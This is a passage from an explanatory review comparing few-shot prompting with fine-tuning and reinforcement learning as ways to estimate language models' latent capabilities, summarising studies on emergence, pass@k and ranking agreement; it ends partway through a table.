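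Whether this carries over to other kinds of task depends on why long prompts help. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by restricting attention so that each example could draw only on nearby examples and the first few in the prompt, while the new message could still draw on all of them. On Banking-77 with 500 examples, accuracy fell only from 80.0 to 77.5 per cent. Since accuracy depended little on the examples drawing on one another, the team concludes that the model mostly looks up those that resemble the new message instead of working out a better rule from the whole set. Lookup suits the council's messages, because a complaint about an overflowing bin has probably come up before. It would help much less with a task that requires a procedure the model doesn't know, however many solved cases the prompt contained.

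The order of the examples also affects accuracy. With 1,169 examples in the prompt, sorting them by label lowered the 32,000-token version's accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points. Differences between random orders mattered less as prompts grew, so an evaluator can avoid this loss by shuffling the examples.

There is less evidence on large models. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy levelled off early, and at least part of the gain came from learning which labels were allowed. They did not fine-tune either model, so the flat curve could mean that the models were near their ceilings or that prompting had reached its limit. They also cite *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), in which Agarwal, Singh and colleagues found that long prompts improved Gemini 1.5's results on writing tasks as well as classification.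 But *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024) found classification tasks where longer prompts did not always help. Bertsch and colleagues reply that on those tasks the models either scored near zero with short prompts or were already getting worse with the first few examples.

### Languages that no model has seen

All these comparisons use ordinary test sets, whose data the model may have seen in pre-training, and this could help one method more than the other. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented languages, whose strings of symbols are built by layered rules. For example, one symbol might expand to "9 8 7" or "8 7" with equal probability, and further rules determine the order in which such pieces can appear. The model sees valid strings, with no instructions, and has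 to learn the rules from them.

To score the model, Ghosh and colleagues check whether it gives valid strings a higher probability than strings they have broken, for instance by changing a symbol or two. The score is the chance that a random valid string gets a higher probability than a random broken one, so guessing gives a score of 0.5. They argue that this allows a fair comparison because changing the prompt or the weights shifts the raw probabilities, regardless of what the model has learned.

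They also took more care than most to treat both methods equally. Both methods used the same strings, in sets of 1 to 1,024. Fine-tuning ran for 50 passes over the data, prompts repeated the examples up to 16 times, and the team compared the best result from each method. They attribute many of the contradictions in earlier research to unequal treatment. Some earlier researchers had trained models for a single pass and then concluded that prompting worked better.

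Across 18 open-weight models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning did better than prompting on new strings from the same language, though prompting came close in a few models. The two methods did equally well on strings from a different language, and both worked only when that language was close to the original. Ghosh and colleagues also reran the MNLI comparison and, like Mosbach and colleagues, found that fine-tuning generalised better. Fine-tuning's advantage on unfamiliar items may therefore be specific to MNLI.

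In Ghosh and colleagues' study, all the models reached about the same high score after fine-tuning. Their few-shot scores differed a great deal. Larger models did better, and results changed with the symbols used to write the language, even when the rules were the same. The gap between few-shot and fine-tuned scores on this task therefore depended mainly on how well each model learned from its prompt. That gives some reason to expect smaller gaps in frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. A low few-shot score in this study was also a poor guide to what a model would achieve after fine-tuning.

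### When prompting wins

In one kind of test, the model scores far higher when prompted than when fine-tuned. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, questions whose answers followed from a set of invented facts but were not stated in it. They either fine-tuned the model on the facts or put the whole set in the prompt, except that they cut the largest sets to an eighth of their size because the model handled very long prompts poorly.

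One set described fictional celebrities. For some, the name always came before the description ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."), and the model had to pick the name that matched a description from four options. It got nearly every question right with all 3,600 training sentences in the prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on the same sentences.

That is worse than the model before fine-tuning, which scored near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The training set also contained other celebrities, whose names did sometimes come after the description, and the fine-tuned model had learned to choose those names whatever the question. So fine-tuning can lower a score, and an evaluator who saw only the fine-tuned score would badly underestimate the model.

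Prompting helped less on the other tests. Its advantage was modest for 100 comparisons between made-up things ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), where the model had to reverse the statement, and still large for 69 short syllogisms. Another test used a web of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Prompting had a moderate lead there, and the fine-tuned model got some reversals right, perhaps because related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. Both methods did poorly when the training set included only one fact about a category.

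Most of the prompts in these tests held facts, whereas few-shot prompts hold solved examples. A prompted model has to reverse a relation stated in its prompt, while a fine-tuned model has to recall the relation from a cue it never saw in training. A preliminary test came closest to ordinary few-shot evaluation. It used an invented procedure similar to taking derivatives, and the model had to combine rules in new ways. Prompting again did better than fine-tuning, especially with few examples.

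Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by prompting a model to write rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions from the facts, then adding these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as prompting on the celebrity questions, and better in many of the other tests. Fine-tuning on the original set alone therefore fell well short of the model's maximum performance, which somewhat more compute could approach.

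### A prompt full of examples as a check on fine-tuning

A commenter on the forum post *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* proposed, as a practical test, that fine-tuning will fail wherever a prompt full of examples does. The post is by Olli Järviniemi and a researcher who writes as meemi.

The post tested whether GPT-3.5 could do two calculations at once without writing down any steps. In one task, the prompt listed the values of two functions, f and g, that each shuffle the numbers from 1 to 6. The model had to immediately give a sum such as f(3) + g(5), which would be 4 if the lists contained f(3) = 1 and g(5) = 3. Harder versions applied each function twice. After the team fine-tuned the model on 900 examples through OpenAI's service, it solved the simple version nearly every time but could not solve the version with both functions applied twice, despite several attempts to make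 the training easier.

A commenter found these failures suspicious and thought OpenAI's service might be using a less compute-intensive method, such as LoRA, rather than training the whole model. He suggested filling a 128,000-token prompt with examples. If the model still could not do the task, there would be no reason to expect fine-tuning to work. If it could, the service would be at fault and the post's results would be uninformative.

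The team replied that it had already tried prompting with 50 examples. GPT-3.5 scored about 60 per cent on a single function applied twice, compared with 17 to 25 per cent for various kinds of guessing. With two functions, it failed even on f(x) + g(y), where it had scored nearly 100 per cent after fine-tuning. The team concluded that fine-tuning gives considerably better capabilities than many-shot prompting.

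This is a clear counterexample to the claim that failure with 50 examples predicts failure after training. It is weaker evidence about prompts with many examples, because the team did not run the test the commenter proposed. Their version of GPT-3.5 had a context window of only 16,000 tokens. If the 50 examples filled that window, each took about 320 tokens, and all 900 training examples would have needed 288,000. The comparison also involves only one old model and was reported briefly in a comment. Models with million-token context windows could now fit the whole training set in a prompt, so someone could repeat the experiment with equal data.

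The ban on writing down steps also matters. A model that could first write "f(3) = 1, g(5) = 3" could easily compute the sum, and a prompt that allowed this would probably have closed the gap without any training. Evaluators who use few-shot prompts to look for a hidden ability should let the model reason at length, unless they specifically want to know what it can do without reasoning.

Ghosh and colleagues provide better evidence against the negative claim. They gave models the same strings from invented languages in the prompt and in fine-tuning, and some models learned the languages well from fine-tuning but poorly from the prompt. The task is artificial and the models are small, but the result does not depend on fine-tuning having more data.

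A failed fine-tune also does not establish that an ability is missing. In another of the post's tasks, fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples failed, in almost every variation, to teach GPT-3.5 to add the third terms of two number sequences. The cause could be the model or the fine-tuning service, and outsiders could not tell which. According to one comment, OpenAI's prices seemed too low to cover storing a full copy of the weights for each customer, which would fit the suspicion about LoRA. The team tried to check by fully fine-tuning open-weight models but did not have enough memory even for models with 7 billion parameters.

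### The format of the training data

Chess experiments on the same family of models show that a fine-tuned score can also depend on how the data is laid out. Before fine-tuning, a chat version of GPT-3.5 made illegal moves in about 5 per cent of positions with the best prompt and in over 25 per cent with the worst. Adding a sentence that repeated the task helped a lot, while adding examples of the correct output format hurt. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model for each prompt. After that, the wording of the prompt made little difference, but its layout still mattered. The models did better when each prompt gave the whole game so far as a single block of standard chess notation than when it gave every move as a separate chat message.

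None of the fine-tuned copies made legal moves as reliably as a related model that OpenAI had not trained for chat. Without fine-tuning, and with a plain game record as its prompt, that model made illegal moves in at most 0.25 per cent of positions. The chat format, or the training for it, seems to have hidden some of the ability, and this amount of fine-tuning did not bring it back. One reader objected that the researchers may have trained too little, and that chess is a special case because GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge number of games in standard notation. Both objections are reasonable and bear on how common the problem is, but anyone who had tried only the move-by-move layout would still have underestimated the model.

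Smaller choices have similar effects. Lampinen and colleagues found that splitting documents into single sentences greatly improved fine-tuning on the celebrity data but made it worse on the web of facts. Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning with 16 RTE examples worked better when the model answered "Yes" or "No" in words than when it used a new output layer with random starting weights. Liu and colleagues gained 2.6 points by adding terms to the training loss that lower the probability of wrong answers and correct for answer length. An evaluator who fine-tunes an open-weight model to estimate a closed model's ceiling should therefore try several training setups and keep the best.

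### Gaps by task, data and model

The table gives the fine-tuned score minus the prompted score. Where the original results appear only as curves, it gives the direction.

| Task | Model | Examples: prompt / training | Fine-tuned minus prompted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | GPT-3 | 6 / far more | +49 points | Hu and colleagues |
| Nine language tasks | T0, 11 billion | 0 / 20–70 | +5.5 points | Liu and colleagues |
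| MNLI and RTE, ordinary items | OPT, up to 30 billion | 16 / 16 | About 0 | Mosbach and colleagues |
| HANS, after RTE examples | OPT, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion | 16 / 16 | +12, +11 and −2 points | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Sorting messages, small training set, LoRA | Llama-2-7B | Equal numbers | Usually negative | Bertsch and colleagues |
| Sorting messages, full fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B | Up to 2,000 / far more | Positive on most tasks | Bertsch and colleagues |
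| Invented language, new strings | 18 models, up to 13 billion | Equal, up to 1,024 | Positive for most models | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Strings from another invented language | The same 18 models | Equal, up to 1,024 | About 0 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Reversed facts about celebrities | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3,600 / 3,600 | Strongly negative; about 0 with added inferences | Lampinen and colleagues |
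| f(x) + g(y) with no written steps | GPT-3.5 | 50 / 900 | From failure to nearly 100 per cent | *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* |

The gap between prompting and fine-tuning tends to be small when both use the same amount of data and when the task is familiar, such as sorting messages by topic or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Model size also seems to help, since the 30-billion-parameter OPT model had no gap on HANS and larger models learned the invented languages better from prompts. The gap grows when fine-tuning can use far more examples than fit in the prompt, or when the model has to carry out an unfamiliar procedure without writing out the steps. Equal data did not close the gap on the invented languages, so longer prompts alone will not make few-shot evaluation a reliable proxy.

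All these tasks have short answers that a program can check, and none of the models is more recent than 2024. A test of whether a current model can carry out a cyberattack differs in both respects. The attack takes many steps, and few people could write enough solved examples to fill a prompt or a training set.

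## Tasks where few-shot scores are near chance

Most of the comparisons so far used tasks on which the prompted model did better than guessing. When a model does no better than guessing, its few-shot score is almost useless for predicting what training would achieve, because a model that can nearly do the task gets the same score as one that is far from being able to.

Suppose two models answer 400 four-option questions with a few examples in the prompt. One scores 25 per cent and the other 26. After the same fine-tuning, the first scores 30 per cent and the second 60. Guessing gives 25 per cent on average, with a standard error of about 2 points, so the 1-point difference between the few-shot scores could easily be due to chance. An evaluator would need about 15,000 questions to tell 25 from 26 per cent with any confidence, and even then a 1-point lead would not predict a 30-point lead after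 fine-tuning.

Correcting for guessing makes the change easier to see. If a model can answer a share s of the questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, it scores s + (1 − s)/4. On that assumption, the second model's share rose from about 1 per cent to 47 per cent, while the first model's reached only 7 per cent. The second model may already have had the ability but been unable to show it in this format, or the training may have taught it.

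### Fine-tuning moves the point where models leave the floor

On some tasks, models stay at chance as developers scale them up, then start to improve once they pass a certain point. Researchers call this emergence. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) measured how fine-tuning shifts that point. The study used open-weight OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including checkpoints from various stages of pre-training. The tasks were MMLU (four-option exam questions), GSM8K (school maths word problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

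The checkpoints were ranked by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on the tasks, both when prompted and when fine-tuned. Checkpoints from one small model can therefore stand in for a series of separate models.

If L is the loss, the team describes the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

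B is the floor score, E is the loss at which models begin to score above it, and A is how fast they improve as loss falls further. Fine-tuning raised E on every task, so weaker models scored above the floor. More fine-tuning data raised E further. On CoLA, fine-tuning on all the data raised E so much that even the weakest checkpoint scored above the floor.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the two models above. Suppose scores rise above the 25 per cent floor once loss falls below 1.6 for prompted models and 2.0 for fine-tuned ones, then increase by 100 percentage points per unit drop in loss. Models with losses of 1.95 and 1.65 both score 25 per cent when prompted, apart from noise, but 30 and 60 per cent after fine-tuning. A few-shot test can't distinguish between models with losses from 1.6 to 2.0, though their fine-tuned scores range from 65 down to 25 per cent.

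A small rise in score after fine-tuning may be weak evidence of capability. Fine-tuned models that had not reached the point of emergence still scored slightly above the few-shot floor. Snell and colleagues think this is largely because the models had learned trivial regularities, such as which answer is most common. Always giving the most common answer from the GSM8K training set scores 2.6 per cent on the test set. The first model's rise from 25 to 30 per cent could have a similar cause.

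On MMLU, going from no examples to five in the prompt did not meaningfully change the point at which models begin to score above chance. Adding a prefix of trained vectors didn't either, although it did help models that were already above chance. LoRA, even at rank 1, moved the point about as far as full fine-tuning did. The team suggests that changing the weights may therefore be necessary, but allows that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might do more than five. Bertsch and colleagues saw large gains from prompts of that length, but their models were already well above chance with ten examples.

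A finer score, such as the probability a model gives to the correct answer, does not always show gradual improvement. Snell and colleagues used this score on MMLU and CommonsenseQA and still found a flat stretch followed by a sudden improvement. Other researchers had argued that emergence is an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring and that this probability would rise smoothly.

### How far ahead the fitted law predicts

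The team then fitted an equation for how the point of emergence moves with D, the number of training examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

To fit it, they fine-tuned six to nine checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model on random subsets of each training set. Nearly all these checkpoints scored at chance when prompted. They then set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt to predict the point at which prompted models start to score above chance. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which were not used in the fit, already scored above chance, so they could check the prediction against those models.

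| Task | Predicted loss at emergence | Actual loss | Compute ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |

For the last column, the team removed the strongest checkpoints until the prediction failed. The figure compares the pre-training compute of the first model to score above chance with that of the strongest checkpoint needed for a successful prediction. The team counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 of the true loss. This margin is fairly generous, since going from 34 to 70 billion parameters in Meta's Llama 2 family lowered the loss by only 0.075.

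The predictions were also fragile. On CommonsenseQA, removing the strongest checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985, and using one random subset of each size instead of two could raise it to 1.557. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded. Snell and colleagues could predict across about a fourfold increase in compute, which they contrast with the thousandfold extrapolation that OpenAI reported for tasks on which models were already improving.

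They also tested APPS, a harder programming benchmark. Prompted Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters each solved 0.04 per cent of the problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16 per cent. Fine-tuning again moved the point of emergence towards weaker models. The fitted law predicted that prompted models would reach that point at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave 225 to 830 billion. No larger Llama 2 model was available to test the prediction, so the APPS results support the shift but not the accuracy of the forecast.

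Predicting from other models' few-shot results takes less compute. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) trained a small neural network on records of prompted tests from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks. The network explained 94 per cent of the variation in scores on emergent tasks and 95 per cent on the rest. But it could learn from records of the same task with other models or other numbers of examples, which often included the jump in scores. The paper also left out tasks on which every model scored zero. The method therefore cannot help predict a capability that no model has yet shown, and it predicts prompted scores, not fine-tuned ones.

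### A capability that few-shot tests report as absent

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to predict prompted scores, whereas an evaluator of a closed model has the prompted score and wants to predict the fine-tuned one. If the prompted score is at chance, their results suggest that fine-tuning may raise it above chance, perhaps by a lot, or that the model may be too weak for the same fine-tuning to help. The evaluator can't tell which from the few-shot score.

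A few-shot score at chance shows only that a handful of examples in the prompt did not get the model to do the task, not that the model cannot do it. A modest amount of training may be enough to show otherwise. The smallest training sets with which Snell and colleagues still saw models score above chance often had only a few hundred examples, which is within reach of a small team.

The same result is useful as an early warning for developers, who can fine-tune their own models. If a model is at chance on a dangerous task when prompted but well above it after fine-tuning, a somewhat larger successor may manage the task from a prompt alone. This evidence is limited because the four main tasks are short and all emerge in models well below the 2024 frontier, let alone today's. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less where a model has to combine many skills, as agents do.

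### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Guessing rarely solves maths and programming problems with open answers, so a low score on them can still reflect some ability. A model may solve a given problem once in a hundred attempts, and reinforcement fine-tuning can build on those successes.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek drew attention to this in 2025 with the "zero" approach it introduced alongside its R1 model. The approach applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no supervised training on solutions first. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments of the same kind on Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, a set of easier problems.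 The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

| Problems | Attempts | Before training | After 150 steps | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH, training set | 1 | 9.9 | 26.1 | 42.5 |
| Omni-MATH, training set | 256 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 64.3 |
| Omni-MATH, test set | 1 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 28.3 |
| Omni-MATH, test set | 256 | 69.1 | 68.3 | 63.9 |
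| MATH500 | 1 | 34.5 | 74.4 | 76.3 |
| MATH500 | 256 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

With one attempt per problem, training nearly tripled the score on new Omni-MATH problems and more than doubled the score on MATH500. These gains are probably larger than the gap between few-shot and trained scores, because Yue and colleagues put no examples in the prompt so that they could test the base and trained models under the same conditions. Without examples, a base model often gives badly formatted or nonsensical answers, and a few solved problems in the prompt would correct some of that without any training.

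### Counting success over many attempts

The rows for 256 attempts use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators usually run a larger number n and count the correct ones, c. For each problem, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains no correct one. With 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

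Pass@k can distinguish between models that score the same with a single attempt. For example, one model might solve every problem in a set 1 per cent of the time, while another always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest. Both score 1 per cent with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the first scores 92 per cent and the second still scores 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning would therefore have correct answers to reward on almost every problem with the first model, but on only 1 per cent of problems with the second. Outsiders can measure pass@k on a closed model because it requires only repeated prompts and a way to check the answers.

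In Yue and colleagues' experiments, pass@k was only a loose guide to the score after training. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and the trained models' one-attempt scores on new Omni-MATH problems were between 24 and 28 per cent. As an estimate of those scores, the base model's pass@256 of 69 per cent was more than 40 points too high, while its one-attempt score was 14 to 18 points too low. On MATH500, pass@256 was the closer of the two. Pass@256 is safer to use as a sign that there is room to improve than as a forecast. Because this comparison includes only one base model, it can't show whether pass@256 would correctly predict which of several models gains most.

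The measure also fails when repeated guessing is likely to produce the right answer. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include the right answer 94 per cent of the time. This problem affects even the AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the answer to 64 per cent of the problems within 1,024 attempts at each, the number Yue and colleagues used for the AIME.

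One study checked whether a base model's correct answers to hard problems were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, the study examined the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 hardest problems the model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. On the AIME, the study first removed problems that the model could occasionally get right without reasoning, which left 18 of 30. The model answered seven of the hardest ones correctly, and for five it had at least one valid solution. Programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, showed the same pattern as maths.

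### New ability or rare successes made common

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as practised in 2025, makes a model's rare successes common but does not add new ability. Across several model families and kinds of task, trained models did better with few attempts, but base models overtook them with more attempts. On the AIME, the base model solved 23 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although the team checked this on only two problems.

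In one of its correct AIME solutions, the base model first calculates that a negative number of residents own all four items in the question. It then writes that there must be an error, tries again twice and reaches the right answer. The base model can therefore correct itself in this way without reinforcement learning, at least occasionally.

The way several of the algorithms learn would explain the limit. They compare the reward for each answer with the average for other answers to the same problem, so if all the answers are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Yue and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem in training. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, eight answers will include a correct one about 8 per cent of the time. At a success rate of one in 10,000, that falls to 0.08 per cent, so there is hardly ever a correct answer to reinforce.

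*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, at least for training with a curriculum, which controls the difficulty of the problems during training. There is some reason to expect this to work. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate on harder ones from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the harder ones start to provide a signal too. Yue and colleagues do not rule this out, and they suggest that better exploration, or letting the model act over many turns and learn from the results, might take it beyond its starting point. They also found that sampling 32 answers per problem instead of eight helped slightly at high k, and they left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually surpass the base model.

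Their own results contain a possible exception. Among about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model never did, though this could easily be luck. There is better evidence for the opposite trend, in which the trained model fails on problems the base model could solve. This is partly because the trained model gives less varied answers, but the base model stayed ahead at high k even after the team made the trained model's answers equally varied.

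What counts as "already in the base model" depends on how many attempts are allowed, as does Li and Liu's definition of elicitation. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. They base their argument on successes within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is few enough to run in practice.

How much fine-tuning adds to a user's capability depends on whether they can check the model's answers. A user who can test whether a program works can sample 256 attempts and keep one that does, so they can already achieve the base model's pass@256 without training. If the user cannot check, they need the first answer to be right, and the rise from 10 to 25 per cent is a real gain in capability for them, whether or not it counts as new ability.

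Other kinds of training can raise a model above its base model's pass@k. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. It did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tried. When fine-tuning can use solutions from a stronger model, a base model's failure in all 256 attempts is weak evidence that fine-tuning will fail.

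### How little training brings an ability out

If a small amount of training lifts a model's score well above chance, the model probably had the ability already. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 random parameters recovered up to half the gap to full fine-tuning. Recovering 95 per cent of it took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, about as many as the smallest LoRA updates train in a single matrix of a large model. Recovery followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

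A rough calculation supports elicitation as the explanation. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, the same as 200 characters of plain text. A method for solving maths problems would hardly fit in that space, so most of what the training recovered must have come from the weights it did not change.

However, part of the recovered gap may come from learning the answer format. A model that writes "The answer is probably the third option" when the scorer accepts only "C" can score much higher after very little training without getting better at the questions. Donoway and colleagues describe this in a toy model where the format is simple and learned quickly, while the ability takes more data to learn. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Evaluators who skip this step could mistake improved formatting for a latent ability.

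*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. With the same training, the 1.5- and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting held-out traces. A rank-1 LoRA, with 0.03 per cent as many trainable parameters, also produced large gains in the 32-billion version. The larger model therefore probably had most of the ability already. The smaller ones may have lacked it, or they may have needed more data or a different kind of training to show it.

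To separate elicitation from teaching, researchers need models for which they already know whether training elicited or taught a capability. *Quantifying Elicitation* offers its parameter counts only as a "potential route" to the distinction. *Bits That Count* uses controlled experiments to link the amount of information absorbed in training to whether the model already had relevant knowledge. It reports that these patterns reliably distinguish elicitation from teaching on tasks ranging from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning.

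Donoway and colleagues' toy models suggest that when a model is being taught a task made of many separate pieces, each new example becomes more valuable as the model gets close to having seen every piece, then less valuable once it has seen them all. With random labels, the measure totals about zero, so it does not count memorising the training set as learning.

An average score can still hide an ability that matters on only a few items. If learning a rule improves the score by 1 bit on each item it applies to, but it applies to only 2 per cent of the test, the average improves by only 0.02 bits. Fine-tuning could therefore fully bring out a dangerous skill while barely changing the score on a broad benchmark.

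## Whether few-shot scores predict how models rank after fine-tuning

Even if few-shot scores are far below what models could reach with fine-tuning, they might still predict which of several models would do best after it. To test this, researchers need many models that they can both prompt and fine-tune. So far these have been small open-weight models, and the results depend heavily on how much the models differ from one another.

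### Measuring agreement between two rankings

The pairwise ranking error is the share of model pairs that few-shot scores put in the wrong order, judged by the models' scores after fine-tuning. Suppose models A, B, C and D score 20, 30, 40 and 50 with examples in the prompt, and 70, 80, 75 and 85 after fine-tuning. Only B and C change places, so the error is 1 of 6 pairs, or 17 per cent.

Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs in the same order, subtracts the number in the opposite order, and divides by the total:

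τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random guessing gives about 0. If there are no ties, the error is (1 − τ)/2, so each measure determines the other. Tau can also compare two rankings that both come from prompting. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to check whether a ranking of text-generation methods stays the same when the prompt template changes.

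Some researchers report Pearson's correlation instead, which measures how close the scores lie to a straight line. It can be high even when many pairs of models are in the wrong order, if scores vary widely across the models. Suppose six models score 10, 11, 50, 51, 90 and 91 before fine-tuning, and the two models in each close pair swap scores afterwards. The correlation is above 0.999, but 3 of the 15 possible pairs are in the wrong order.

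### Fifty versions of one small model

*Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test. The team continued the pre-training of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in 50 different ways. Some versions learned to predict the next token, others to fill in gaps in a text, and others a mixture of such tasks. The team also varied the proportions of data sources, selected documents by length, and labelled documents with their source.

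They then fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning (five datasets), answering questions using retrieved documents (four), and answering questions from memory (two).

Before fine-tuning, the team took five measurements that might predict the results. Two were perplexities, one for next-token prediction and one for gap-filling. A higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well. The other three were few-shot scores, one for each kind of task. The prompts had one example for commonsense reasoning and five for each of the other two kinds.

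The 50 versions make 1,225 pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each predictor picked the wrong model; guessing would give 50%.

| Predictor | Commonsense | Questions with documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 66.8 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Gap-filling perplexity | 29.7 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 42.7 | 43.1 | 47.5 |
| Few-shot, questions with documents | 30.4 | 23.4 | 29.6 |
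| Few-shot, questions from memory | 56.3 | 55.3 | 53.3 |
| Average of all five | 37.8 | 40.2 | 43.6 |
| Trained classifier | 24.7 | 27.3 | 24.7 |

An evaluator would normally use the few-shot score on the same task. For questions with documents, that score had an error of 23.4 per cent, or a tau of 0.53. It was only slightly better than guessing for commonsense reasoning, and no better than guessing for questions from memory. The few-shot score on questions with documents predicted the rankings on both of those tasks much better than their own few-shot scores did. One possible reason is that such a small model remembers few of the answers, so the scores from memory are all low and their order is largely due to chance.

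Next-token perplexity was worse than guessing at predicting how models rank after fine-tuning, probably because some of the versions trained on gap-filling learned new tasks well but predicted the next token poorly. Snell and colleagues found that pre-training loss tracked both prompted and fine-tuned scores. The two results are compatible because Snell's checkpoints came from one family of models, whereas Zeng's versions had different training objectives.

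The classifier is a set of decision trees trained on all five measurements. The team trained it on pairs drawn from 30 of the versions, using their fine-tuned scores, and tested it on pairs from the other 20, repeating this with 20 random splits. On the same test pairs, the few-shot score on questions with documents had errors of 31.3, 27.6 and 31.7 per cent, so the classifier helped on two tasks and made almost no difference on the third. A classifier trained on one task also did nearly as well on the others. Zeng and colleagues report that their predictors cut the error by over 50 per cent, but the comparison is with next-token perplexity, which did worse than chance.

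Accuracy also depended on how far apart two models scored after fine-tuning. The best predictors did little better than chance on the 20 per cent of pairs with the closest scores, but were right about 90 per cent of the time on the 20 per cent with the widest gaps. A developer using the classifier would have had to keep its top seven or eight candidates to be sure of including the best version.

All 50 versions started from the same model and were the same size, which makes them harder to rank than models with very different amounts of pre-training. The study shows that few-shot rankings can fail when models are similar, as competing frontier models may be, but it doesn't show that these rankings are useless.

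### Choosing the better of two answers

Standard benchmarks may be an even worse guide when post-training aims at long, open-ended answers. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a weak correlation between base models' scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and their instruction-tuned versions' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice. They argue that multiple-choice tests mostly measure recall, whereas post-training depends on whether a model can learn to produce good answers.

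Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so asking them for medical advice would not reveal much. Li and colleagues instead test whether a base model can recognise the better of two answers. To make each pair, Gemini 3 Pro writes one answer that meets every criterion on a list and another of similar length that fails only certain ones. GPT-4.1 checks both, and Gemini revises them until they pass. In an example about cardiac arrest, the worse answer might recommend a drug substitution that goes against the guidelines, while the rest of its advice remains sound.

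The test contains 28,683 pairs of answers covering medicine, law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. A model's score is the share of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the better answer than to the worse one. The prompt includes two solved examples, so this is also a few-shot evaluation, but the model judges answers instead of writing them.

Across base models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, few-shot scores correlated above 0.9 with the scores of the released instruction-tuned versions on open-ended tests. But a high correlation is easier to get across such a wide range of sizes, even if similar models are ranked in the wrong order. Different companies also post-trained the released versions with their own data and methods, so the scores of those versions do not isolate what the base models contributed.

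A smaller experiment avoids that second problem. The team gave three models the same reinforcement learning on HealthBench for 200 steps.

| Base model | Score for choosing the better medical answer | Place after training |
|---|---|---|
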